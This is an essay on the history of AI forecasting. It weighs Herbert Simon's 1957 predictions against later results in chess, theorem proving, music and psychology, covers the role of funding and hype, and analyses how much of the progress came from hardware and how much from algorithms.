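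Demonstrations could mislead people without any false statements. In 1962 Joseph Weizenbaum published an article about a program that played gomoku, a five-in-a-row board game. Someone else had written the program using a simple method he had designed. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he was interested in its ability to "create and maintain a wonderful illusion of spontaneity". He remarked that observers often feel slightly fooled once they understand such a program. The Russian sentences translated in 1954 and SHRDLU's scripted dialogue had a similar effect, because each program did what it appeared to do, but only on examples that suited it.

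Some famous results hold up when checked. Moews and Shrager's 2026 reconstruction of the Logic Theorist confirmed what its makers said the program could do, although the makers expected too much to follow from it.

### Selling the future to a few sponsors

Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, treats "artificial intelligence" as a brand that the field's founders invented to win money for the Dartmouth workshop. The name covered theorem provers, robots and game-playing programs, so success at any one of them could look like progress towards general intelligence. Haigh, drawing on Agar's work, points out that the shared name also made researchers vulnerable, because a critic who denied that the parts were connected, as Lighthill did, threatened the whole field.

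AI researchers had few funders to whom they could sell this brand. In the 1960s ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together, mostly at MIT and Stanford. It did not hold formal competitions between proposals or require specific results. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, had taught at MIT. He funded MIT generously, went back to work there, and later returned to ARPA.

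Because there were so few sponsors, laboratories had good reason to promise quick success. But researchers had less need to do so when a sponsor demanded no particular result. Haigh is inclined to see the founders of AI as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions. He quotes Philip Agre, who trained at MIT and thought that if AI served the military, "it enjoyed a wildly indulgent master". The unsigned Stanford notes of 1972, which frankly gave a range of five to 500 years, are consistent with sponsors having put little pressure on researchers to promise results.

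Researchers' forecasts depended on their audience as well as on funding. Claude Shannon was cautious in front of his colleagues at the 1961 panel, but Mitchell quotes him saying in a television film that same year that he confidently expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. If even one of the field's more cautious members spoke so differently in public, historians who rely on public statements will overestimate how optimistic researchers were.

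Garvey thinks the forecasts of 1957 worked as promises as well as expressions of optimism. He borrows an idea from the philosophy of language, that a promise commits the speaker to a course of action as well as describing the future. Simon and Newell told Bellman that they wanted to "induce some intellectual leaders in our society" to attend to developments they believed were only a decade away. Garvey argues that they succeeded with ARPA, which the US government had created in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

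ARPA's early funding counts against this part of his argument. The agency did not open its computing office until 1962, and most of its early money for AI went to MIT and Stanford. Simon and Newell worked at Carnegie, which Haigh says was not initially at the same level. If the 1957 forecasts had won ARPA over, Simon and Newell should have been among the first to benefit. Personal connections, such as Licklider's with MIT, explain the early grants better.

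Garvey's idea works better for the promises researchers made in their proposals. He quotes Hans Moravec, who recalled that many researchers became caught in "a web of increasing exaggeration". They had promised ARPA too much and delivered much less. They felt they could not promise less in the next proposal, so they promised more.

Suppose a laboratory advances one step with every grant, but promises two steps in its first proposal, three in its second and four in its third. Its shortfall grows from one step to three, even though its rate of progress hasn't changed.

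### Threats in place of promises

Garvey argues that after AI researchers' promises had lost credibility, Feigenbaum revived their funding by presenting Japan as a threat. In a 1981 speech in Tokyo, he praised Japan's Fifth Generation project and called for more international collaboration. As soon as he got home, he began visiting American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about the project.

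Governments responded with $3 billion in funding, six times the budget of the Japanese project, although much of it was for computing in general. Britain's Alvey project had $500 million, the European ESPRIT programme had $1.5 billion over five years, and Strategic Computing had $1 billion. Thirteen American companies also formed MCC, the consortium that later housed Cyc. Feigenbaum said years later that his book with McCorduck had "definitely helped sell" Strategic Computing.

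He may have been sincere, since DENDRAL and MYCIN had given him real grounds for confidence in expert systems. But the episode shows that the size of a budget can reflect fear of a competitor more than the state of the technology.

### The 1984 panel

*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel discussion about whether the AI boom would end badly, held at the annual conference of American AI researchers in Austin, Texas, in August 1984. Drew McDermott opened by describing a worst case for the next five years.

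| McDermott's worst case | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles "fail to roll" | DARPA ended the vehicle project in 1987 and moved money to numerical computing |
| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere and Japan's government abandons computing | The project ran until 1992 and reached its target speed, but few companies wanted its software |
| Every start-up company fails | The market for expert systems and AI workstations collapsed, but some companies survived |
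| Researchers rename their projects to avoid the term "AI" | Mitchell, who finished her doctorate in 1990, received advice to keep the term out of her job applications |

Haigh writes that the collapse took place just as McDermott had described. This slightly overstates the match, though it is impressive. But McDermott was not forecasting a collapse. He said that some people already called such a collapse the "AI Winter", by analogy with nuclear winter, and that he did not think even a milder version was very likely. Mitchell quotes the scenario as a warning but leaves out this reservation.

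Roger Schank of Yale told the panel's audience that a colleague, Eugene Charniak, had said ten years earlier that Schank was promising too much. Schank had replied that he thought he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them," he said, adding that fifty years might not be enough.

Schank thought the press was irrelevant. He feared large companies, which were setting up AI groups and staffing many of them with people with little training. When those groups disappointed their employers, he expected the companies' presidents to complain to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense.

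John McDermott, who had designed R1, doubted disappointment would have this effect. He considered several false beliefs a customer might have, such as that an expert system never makes a mistake or that anyone can build one after a day's training. In each case he expected the customer to become better informed, not to turn against AI. Ron Ohlander of DARPA predicted some companies would fail but government money would continue. He had seen the Navy's computing projects run late and over budget for years, yet the government kept buying because enough of them succeeded.

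The forecasts were too hopeful, but the AI winter does not prove that exaggeration caused it. The cost of maintaining expert systems could have ruined the market by itself, because a product that costs more than it saves will lose its customers even if its makers describe it accurately. An audience member had asked which expert systems besides R1 had succeeded in the previous five years. John McDermott could name several, but he did not know how much companies used them or how much money they saved.

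### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

Simon's ten-year deadline passed in 1967, so if sponsors punish broken promises, there should be signs of it by the early 1970s. Garvey and Mitchell both describe an AI winter in the 1970s. Feigenbaum remembered the period as the "end of Eden and the beginning of the real world". According to Moravec, ARPA officials felt duped by researchers and decided to teach some of them a lesson by cutting contracts worth two million dollars a year to almost nothing.

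Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, argues that the AI winter of the 1970s is largely a myth. His main evidence is that membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), nearly tripled between 1973 and 1978, supposedly the depth of the winter. It grew about 23 percent a year in that period, compared with about 19 percent a year between 1969 and 1973. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. In Google's collection of scanned books, the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common through the 1970s, after a pause in the mid-1960s, a period writers often call a golden age.

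These figures measure interest rather than funding, so they do not rule out deep cuts at the famous laboratories. Haigh notes that people from those laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, and so shaped how the field remembers the decade. But conditions varied even there, and Danny Hillis found the MIT laboratory growing very quickly in 1974. Yearly budgets for each laboratory would be better evidence than membership lists or memories.

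So it is likely that some leading laboratories ran painfully short of money but the field as a whole did not decline. It is also unclear how much broken promises caused the shortage. Congress tied ARPA's research money to military needs in 1973 because politicians feared that the armed forces had too much influence over universities. Laboratories doing basic research in AI would have had trouble under the new law even if they had met every deadline.

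### Mitchell's four fallacies

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, offers an explanation that does not depend on money. She thinks that people overestimate progress because they misunderstand intelligence, including their own, and she describes four common mistakes:

- People commit the first-step fallacy when a program succeeds at a narrow task.
- They assume that what is easy for a person is easy for a machine. Because we see, walk and chat without effort, we don't notice how complicated these activities are.
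- They are misled by wishful mnemonics. Mitchell extends McDermott's complaint to the names of tests, such as the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. A program could beat people on such a test by exploiting statistical patterns in it, and journalists then reported that machines were better than humans at answering questions.
- They assume that intelligence is all in the brain, so that a machine can have it without a body.

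Mitchell illustrates the second mistake with Simon, who once said that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than 100 milliseconds, about the time a person needs to recognise their mother. That would exclude most of perception. But Simon's forecast about jobs does not fit this pattern, because he expected people to keep an advantage in rough physical work. In a 1960 passage that Haigh quotes, he imagined that a larger share of workers would be "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers" (a mahout drives an elephant) and a smaller share would be scientists and executives.

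Some of Mitchell's other examples look weaker now than they did in 2021. She illustrated the first mistake with a description of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as a "step toward general intelligence". Larger and better-trained models of the same kind now write software and prove theorems, so the description was true, though it may have rested on a bad argument. Mitchell left open whether larger networks and more data would be enough.

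Her account still explains why people with no laboratory to support made the same mistakes, which the financial account cannot. I. J. Good had no AI program for ARPA to fund, yet his forecast dates were as early as Simon's. The optimists in Michie's 1972 survey also had little to gain, since answering a questionnaire was unlikely to win them a grant.

### Why graphics kept its promises

Haigh points out that computer scientists also made overconfident forecasts about graphics, databases, scientific computing and communication by computer, and that the technology eventually surpassed those forecasts. This is the strongest evidence against blaming the gap mainly on hype. ARPA supported early work on graphics through the same office and in the same informal way, and the machines were just as expensive. Drew McDermott also believed people in other fields had faults as bad as those he mocked in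 AI. If such habits were enough to produce a lasting gap, computer graphics should have one too. The comparison would be more convincing if Haigh listed the forecasts, since some may have been less ambitious than Simon's.

Chess also counts against this view. A chess program's name cannot improve its rating, and anyone could watch it lose, yet Simon's forecast was thirty years too early. He had clear evidence of how well existing programs played, but he misjudged how hard it would be to write a better one.

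If the difference that AI Impacts found between public statements and surveys also applied in the 1960s, presentation may account for about a decade of the gap. That would leave most of the gap unexplained for a forecast of human-level AI by 1980.

Presentation and money could still have affected the programs by changing what researchers worked on. Schank described this at the 1984 panel. An ARPA official had told him that the agency had more research money than researchers to spend it on, while companies were hiring the people who might have done the work. Schank thought AI programs needed enormous amounts of knowledge, which people would have to put in unless the programs could learn it. He also thought fewer and fewer researchers were working on such hard problems, and he worried that students entering the field would believe a doctorate meant building another expert system.

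## Whether the forecasts were wrong or only late

In September 1998 the computer scientist William Rapaport emailed Simon to ask where he had published his chess prediction. Simon sent the reference and added that he regarded all four of his 1957 predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He wrote that in the same position he would make them again, for the same reasons, and joked that some people never seem to learn (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*).

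None of the four predictions had come true by Simon's deadline of November 1967, so taken literally, all four were wrong. He presumably meant the weaker claim that he had seen where computers were heading and had misjudged only how long they would take. Whether that claim holds depends on whether, when and how each prediction later came true.

### Chess

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997 by 3½ points to 2½, twenty-nine and a half years after Simon's deadline. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan put the machine's speed at 200 million positions a second. Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata, in their half of the article, put it at 18 billion positions in three minutes, or 100 million a second.

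Kasparov hinted that IBM had cheated, but according to Chabris, the appeals committee and almost all independent observers thought the allegation unfounded. Crocker (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, raised a better objection. IBM had written Deep Blue specifically to beat Kasparov, and he doubted that it would have survived the qualifying rounds for a world championship. Nobody could check, because IBM retired the machine. But in 2006 Deep Fritz, running on a personal computer, beat the reigning world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by 4 points to 2, so even if Crocker was right, the forecast was at most nine years later than the Kasparov match suggests.

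By the 1990s some experts were too pessimistic rather than too optimistic. After Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue in February 1996, Drew McDermott told his students at Yale that computers would not challenge the best humans for many years. He admitted the error fifteen months later, in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997).

### An important new theorem

The first serious candidate for Simon's second prediction concerns Boolean algebra, the algebra of "or" and "not". Write x + y for "x or y", and n(x) for "not x". In 1933 E. V. Huntington showed that three equations are enough to define this algebra. Two of them state that order and grouping make no difference to "or". The third is:

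n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x

Herbert Robbins soon conjectured that a simpler equation could replace it:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

This is plainly true in ordinary logic, because if "x or y" and "x or not y" both hold, x must hold. Neither man managed the harder task of deriving Huntington's equation from it.

McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, reports that his program EQP, at Argonne National Laboratory, solved the Robbins problem on 10 October 1996. Steve Winker had already shown that Robbins was right if every Robbins algebra contains two elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C), and EQP proved that they all do. The successful search took eight days, and all the attempts together used about five weeks of computer time, according to *Robbins equation* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. Hurd (2004), in *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture*,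 calls EQP's proof the first checkable computer proof of a theorem that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. If it fulfils Simon's forecast, the forecast came true 29 years late.

The importance of the Robbins result is doubtful. Larry Wos, a senior mathematician at Argonne, thought it a far bigger deal than computer chess. But the laboratory's own *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* lists only a few theoretical applications and no practical ones. In *breakthrough in AI*, a mailing-list contributor placed the problem on the fringe between mathematics proper and logic.

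Colton raised a different objection in *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*. Simon had predicted that a computer would "discover and prove" a theorem, but EQP proved one that a person had thought of. Other programs discovered statements but could not prove them. One of these, NumbersWithNames, found that if the divisors of a number add up to a prime, then the number of divisors is also prime. For example, 16 has five divisors (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16), which add up to 31. Colton concluded that by 2002 no computer had both discovered and proved a theorem that mathematicians considered important. This is a fair but demanding reading of Simon's words. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s would not meet the same standard, because Wiles did not discover the theorem himself.

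The results of 2026 were clearly important. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, on which many other mathematical results depend. Two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026). Alpöge had worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for about six weeks. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes how he directed the search towards certain ideas while Claude proposed and developed arguments, and increasingly took the lead.

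Other proofs from 2026 fit Simon's wording better. That November an Anthropic research model proved a conjecture that Leslie Valiant had made in 1979, and the company named the model as the paper's author. The conjecture concerns the permanent, which for a square of four numbers, with a and b above c and d, is ad + bc. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026) explains that computers have a quick method for calculating the almost identical quantity ad − bc and its larger versions. The model proved that no such quick method, using only additions and multiplications, exists for the permanent.

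In December Claude settled the invariant subspace problem. When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every operator of a broad class, acting on a certain infinite-dimensional space, must also keep some smaller part of the space within itself. Claude constructed an operator in this class that has no such subspace. A formal version of Claude's proof passed computer proof checkers, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). According to Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026), Claude started with operators on finite-dimensional spaces that turn every vector into zero if applied often enough. It then linked these spaces into larger and larger systems, with small adjustments that let the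 operators approach a limit in infinitely many dimensions.

People had posed the question, but nobody knew the answer, so the model both discovered it and proved it. By this standard, Simon's second prediction came true 59 years late.

### Music

Simon's third prediction was that within ten years critics would find "considerable aesthetic value" in music composed by a computer. His evidence was a string quartet that the ILLIAC computer had composed using a program by Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson. A judge found the quartet interesting, which is well short of what Simon predicted.

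The composer David Cope came much closer with Experiments in Musical Intelligence, a program he began in 1981 at the University of California, Santa Cruz. It cut a composer's works into short fragments, worked out which could follow which, and recombined them. It also looked for patterns that recurred in several works and kept them intact, because they made the result sound like the composer. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard a piece by Bach and two imitations, one by Cope's program and one by Steve Larson, who taught music theory there. The listeners thought the program's piece was by Bach and Larson's was by the computer.

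Simon's forecast concerned the judgment of critics, not an audience's guess about one piece, and much of what the listeners admired was Bach's own work, rearranged. Iamus, a program at the University of Málaga, wrote contemporary classical music without recombining existing scores, and the London Symphony Orchestra recorded some of it in 2012, to mixed reviews. By 2025 anyone could order a complete song, with vocals, by typing a description. One act made this way had more than a million monthly listeners on Spotify, though its popularity does not establish whether the music has aesthetic value. Because Simon did not specify which critics had to agree, or how many, one can defend 1997 as the date his forecast came true but cannot prove it.

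### Psychology

Psychologists were slow to fulfil the fourth prediction, that most of their theories would be programs or qualitative statements about programs. In *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein looked through the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, whose co-founder was sympathetic to Simon's ideas. In the mid-1960s the Center's computer was in use for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. By 1969 the Center had still not simulated any mental processes. Simon told them that even at Carnegie, most of the younger psychologists "did not become believers".

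Gigerenzer and Goldstein think psychologists accepted the idea of the mind as a computer only once they had personal computers on their desks, from the late 1970s. The idea then spread widely. On a generous reading, many theories of memory and problem solving in the 1980s were qualitative statements about programs. But these theories covered only cognition, which is one part of psychology, and the approach later went out of fashion. Gobet's obituary, *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, records Simon's disappointment in his last years that neural networks and then neuroscience were displacing his kind of psychology.

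Unlike the others, this prediction was about what psychologists would choose to do, and most of them chose otherwise. Better machines alone could not fulfil it.

| Prediction for 1967 | Lenient date | Strict date |
|---|---|---|
| World chess champion | 1997 (30 years late) | 2006 (39 years late) |
| Important new theorem | 1996 (29 years late) | 2026 (59 years late) |
| Music that critics value | 1997 (30 years late) | No agreed test |
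| Most psychological theories as programs | 1980s, for theories of cognition only | Not fulfilled |

### "Any work that a man can do"

The wait for a computer chess champion lasted thirty-nine and a half years, about four times as long as Simon had predicted. According to Gobet, Simon liked to point out that thirty years instead of ten was a rather small error, but thirty years was only the delay beyond the predicted ten. For someone deciding in 1957 what to study or fund, an error of that size was the difference between waiting a few years and waiting an entire career.

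In 1960 Simon claimed that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. If this took four times as long as predicted, as chess did, it would come true in about 2040. There is no particular reason to expect the same factor to apply, but the forecast, 46 years overdue in 2026, could still turn out no worse than the one about chess.

The best evidence that the forecasts may only have been late is the mathematics of 2026. The Hindustan Times reports that people have used AI to solve hundreds of long-standing open problems since September. But proving theorems is a small part of human work, and it suits machines unusually well because a computer can check every step. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that models capable of such proofs "struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast". AI is further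 behind in physical work.

The median respondent in the 2023 survey of AI researchers still expected machines to take decades to outperform people at every task, and until the next century to automate all labour. The respondents answered before the 2026 proofs and would probably give earlier dates now. Forecast dates can also be much too late. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

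### Does the method matter?

Simon had expected chess programs to win by thinking somewhat as people do, using rules of thumb to pick out a few promising moves. Deep Blue examined millions of positions for every one that a grandmaster considers. Simon admitted after the first match that he had not foreseen this. *Deep Blue and human intelligence* (McCarty, 1997) reproduces a New York Times report in which Simon maintained that the machine's mixture of brute force and selectivity was still "not unlike what humans do", except in the ratio of the two. Gobet writes that Simon was pleased when Kasparov lost the second match but disappointed by how Deep Blue had won.

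In their 1997 article, Simon and Munakata tried to salvage part of Simon's original view. Deep Blue's speed had doubled between the two matches, but they estimated that it had four or five moves worth examining at each turn, so looking one turn further ahead would take four or five times as much work. Doubling its speed therefore let it look at most half a turn further ahead. Yet grandmasters had noticed a great improvement in its play. Simon and Munakata inferred that most of this improvement came from better chess knowledge, such as valuing a bishop differently in different pawn formations.

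That is a good argument about one year's improvement, but it is not evidence that Deep Blue played like a person. By their own figures, Deep Blue examined 18 billion positions per move, and a grandmaster almost certainly never examines more than 1,000 branches. The ratio Simon mentioned was therefore about 18 million to one.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein wrote, "Simon had predicted the win, not the route towards it." Whether that is enough depends on what one wants from a forecast. Suppose a man predicts that his town will have electric light within ten years because he is building a windmill. The windmill fails, but a coal-fired station lights the town in time. He should win any bet on electric light, but the windmill's investors have still lost their money.

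Simon's chess prediction was in the same position. He had predicted a digital computer chess champion, and Deep Blue eventually fit that description. But he had based the prediction on progress in heuristic problem solving, which was also supposed to help executives with ill-structured problems. Deep Blue's victory did not support that larger claim, because its method worked on a game with fixed rules and did not help with problems such as setting a sick-leave policy.

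EQP proved the theorem by a method closer to the one Simon had in mind. It had to match expressions with one another, and in one example that Hurd gives, two short expressions match in 1,044,569 ways. A heuristic reduced these to 139, at the risk of discarding the one that led to a proof. The Logic Theorist's heuristics carried the same kind of risk. Simon complained to Colton that theorem provers had largely abandoned heuristics for methods guaranteed to find a proof eventually, but EQP, the most famous of them, still used one.

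In 1997 Simon and Munakata also made a new forecast. They expected pattern recognition to gradually replace speed and brute-force search, and thought programs would have to learn the patterns themselves because programmers could not supply them all. Twenty years later Google's AlphaZero learned chess by playing millions of games against itself. It then beat one of the best conventional programs while examining about 80,000 positions a second, compared with its opponent's 70 million. Its training used vast amounts of computing, but its play was selective, as Simon had always thought good chess should be.

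### The AI effect

People who work in AI have long complained that a task stops counting as intelligence once a machine can do it, which they call the AI effect. Davies (2006), in *Happy Deep Blue Day*, argues that Deep Blue relied mainly on algorithms that AI researchers had devised long before, when computers were too slow to run them effectively. By the time the algorithms succeeded, researchers no longer got credit for them. IBM did not give them credit either. Its answer to the question of whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence, which McCarty also reproduces, began "The short answer is 'no,'" and the longer answer was also no. IBM was selling computers, and the AI label did not help sell them in 1997.

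McDermott accepted one reason for dismissing Deep Blue but rejected another, that it searched blindly, without understanding the position. He argued that any explanation of intelligence must eventually break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, such as the activity of single neurons in the brain. If grandmasters turned out to compare each position with 10,000 they had studied, a computer that did the same would seem just as blind. To McDermott, denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess was like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings.

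His good reason was that Deep Blue was extremely narrow. It could not recognise a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. Early researchers had valued chess because they believed that a machine able to play it well would have many other mental abilities. Once a machine played superbly without them, it was reasonable to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence. The early researchers had been wrong to choose that sign.

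The complaint is fair, then, if the critic has learned nothing about the task except that a machine has done it, but not if the machine's success has shown that the task never required the ability people cared about. A critic can avoid suspicion by naming the next test in advance and accepting the result.

The mathematician Andrew Blumberg came close to doing this in 2026. In July Alpöge announced that an Anthropic model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for almost ninety years. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* quotes Blumberg calling the result "exactly the kind of thing I would expect AI to be able to do". He gave a reason that did not depend on who had found the answer, though his remark sounds like the AI effect. There are a great many polynomials, and machines are better than people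 at checking them one after another. He said a proof would be a different matter. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came four months later, and checking cases in this way could not have produced it.

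## Whether new ideas or faster machines closed the gap

Simon's chess forecast came true thirty years late. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows about 33,000-fold (2^15) in thirty years, so faster machines are an obvious explanation for why the forecast came true at all.

On its own, that factor adds surprisingly little to how far ahead a chess program can look. With 30 legal moves in each position, a program that examines every possibility does 30 times as much work for each extra half-move (one player's turn) it looks ahead. Three extra half-moves take 30^3, or 27,000, times as much work, which uses up nearly all of the speedup from the thirty years.

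The real increase in computing power was larger because people also spent more on it. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) examined five uses of computers, including chess and Go, and found that designers had increased their computing power faster than hardware improved. But even another 1,000-fold increase in computing power adds only two half-moves to the search depth.

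### What one idea was worth

A method called alpha-beta pruning can double the gain. Suppose a program has finished examining move A and knows that it leads to a level position at worst. It then starts on move B and finds that the opponent's first reply wins a rook. The program can stop examining B, because the opponent needs only one good reply to make B worse than A. Unlike the filters in early chess programs, which sometimes discarded the best move, alpha-beta pruning skips only moves that cannot affect the choice.

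The saving depends on the order in which the program tries moves. If it always tries the best move first, looking d half-moves ahead (for even d) with b moves in each position requires examining only 2b^(d/2) − 1 final positions, instead of b^d. For six half-moves in chess, with 30 moves in each position, that is 53,999 positions instead of 729 million. Each extra half-move multiplies the work by about 5.5 on average, the square root of 30, so 33,000 times as much computation adds six half-moves to the search instead of three. Real programs do worse than this ideal, but still far better than a full search.

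In a search six half-moves deep, ideal pruning reduces the number of positions by a factor of 13,500, equivalent to about 27 years of hardware improvement. In a search two half-moves deep, it reduces 900 positions to 59, equivalent to only eight years. Pruning therefore saves more work on a machine fast enough to search deeply.

Alpha-beta pruning was available from the start. McCarthy later recalled that he had recommended it in 1956 to Alex Bernstein, who was writing IBM's chess program and was not convinced. Greenblatt's Mac Hack used it in 1967.

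### Moving chess programs through time

Chess allows a more direct test, because old programs still run and ratings put them on one scale. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed two matches in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). In one, a new program plays an old one on the old program's hardware, and the new program gets less and less computing until the two are level. In the other, the old program gets more and more computing until it can match the new program on modern hardware. Christiano wanted to separate the effects of better software, bigger computers, and software that is better only because it suits bigger computers.

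Hippke had already tried something like the first match. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), he slowed down Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, to imitate older machines. He repeated the work with better speed measurements in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). He made the program play against a copy of itself that had half as much time, then kept halving the time. The ratings below are on the Elo scale, where a player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about 76 percent.

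| Positions examined per move | Stockfish 8's rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 17,100 | 2439 |
| 8,500 | 2238 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

Halving the computing lowers the program's rating by 14 points at the top of the range and by 335 at the bottom. Kasparov's rating in 1997 was about 2860, and Hippke concluded that Stockfish could have played at that level on a good home computer of the same year. The programs that people actually ran on home computers didn't reach that level until about 2006. IBM reached it in 1997 with 30 processors and 480 chips made specially for chess. Better software could therefore have brought home computers to Kasparov's level roughly ten years earlier, without special hardware like IBM's.

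Hippke's table also gives a rough idea of how well Stockfish would have played on a 1970 computer. A well-equipped AI laboratory then had a machine that performed about a million instructions a second. If a program needs 16,000 instructions for each position, the figure Moravec used for Deep Blue, such a machine could examine about 11,000 positions in three minutes. With that many positions per move, Stockfish would play at about 2300, slightly above master level. Mac Hack was rated around 1400 in 1967, and no program reached master level until 1983.

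This guess is generous in some ways, because Stockfish would not have fitted into the memory of a 1970 machine, and Hippke's first study found that modern software's advantage shrinks on very slow computers. Even so, it suggests that chess programmers in 1970 lacked good ideas as well as fast machines. With today's ideas, they might have written a master-level program a decade earlier, though not one at world champion level.

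The reverse experiment, running an old program on new hardware, is harder. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke ran Rebel 6, from a family of programs that was among the strongest between 1980 and 2005, against a current version of Stockfish on the same modern machine. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so he could not tell how much weaker it was. He then compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. The older one needed 32 times as much computing (five doublings) to match the newer one, while good home processors had become eight times as fast (three doublings). Based on very short games, Hippke estimated that better algorithms accounted for 50 to 70 percent of the improvement.

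How much of the progress in computer chess came from software and how much from hardware depends on the level of play being compared. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the computing the winner used. Modern hardware would have reduced the cost of winning by much more than a thousandfold, so hardware mattered more at that level. But a program from 1995 can hardly reach the standard of 2015 on any machine, so software mattered more at the higher level.

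Stockfish's "software" advantage also depends partly on faster machines. Its developers test each change by having the program play thousands of quick games against itself, and keep the change if the new version wins more. Nobody could have done that in 1970, or on the same scale in 1997. Christiano wanted to exclude any chess knowledge that people had obtained with more computing than the old program's developers could have used, but that knowledge is difficult to remove from a finished program.

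### Twenty years of satisfiability

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran a similar test for satisfiability, the true-or-false logic problem at the centre of the theory of NP-completeness. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, they ran three programs from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, on a computer from 1999 and on one from 2019. Each program had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

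| Programs | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Three old programs | 73, 48 and 37 | 76, 71 and 93 |
| Three new programs | 106, 98 and 77 | 188, 190 and 195 |

Twenty years of hardware improvements helped the oldest program, Grasp, solve only three more problems. On average, the old programs solved 53 problems on the old machine and 80 on the new one, while the new programs solved 94 on the old machine and 191 on the new one. Changing only the machine added 27 problems and changing only the programs added 41, a total of 68, but changing both added 138. About half the improvement appeared only when both changed.

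The numbers would differ with other problems. Fichte and colleagues chose a set that was neither hopeless for the old programs nor trivial for the new ones, and warned against generalising from it. An interaction between new ideas and faster machines is still plausible, for the same reason that alpha-beta pruning saves more in a deep search. When the two interact, there is no correct figure for the percentage of progress that came from ideas.

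### The perceptron and its critics

Researchers in chess and satisfiability had working programs to improve. Neural networks are a harder case because they barely worked for decades, even though the central idea already existed.

Chauvet (2018), in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, quotes the January 1957 report in which Frank Rosenblatt proposed the perceptron. Rosenblatt expected that such devices would "ultimately" be able to form concepts, translate languages, collate military intelligence and solve problems by inductive logic. In July 1958 he and the US Navy showed reporters a perceptron simulated on an IBM 704. After about fifty trials, it could tell cards marked on the left from those marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

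The newspaper's list is absurd, but Rosenblatt's own list has proved accurate. Google Translate switched to neural networks in 2016, and language models now do everything else on his list. He gave no date, so his timing can't be judged, but he was right about what kind of machine would do these things when most of the field was wrong.

The problem with the early networks was that no choice of weights lets a single unit switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and stay off otherwise. The unit multiplies each input, which is either 0 or 1, by a weight, adds the results, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold t. It must stay off when both inputs are 0, so t cannot be negative. It must switch on when either input alone is 1, so each weight must be greater than t. The two weights together are then greater than 2t and, since t is not negative, greater than t. The unit therefore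 also switches on when both inputs are 1, when it should stay off.

An extra layer solves the problem. One unit switches on if at least one input is 1, another only if both are, and a third switches on when the first is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert knew this when they published *Perceptrons* in 1969. Their main theorems concerned networks whose units each receive input from a small part of an image. They proved, for example, that such a network cannot determine whether the number of black dots in a large image is odd or even.

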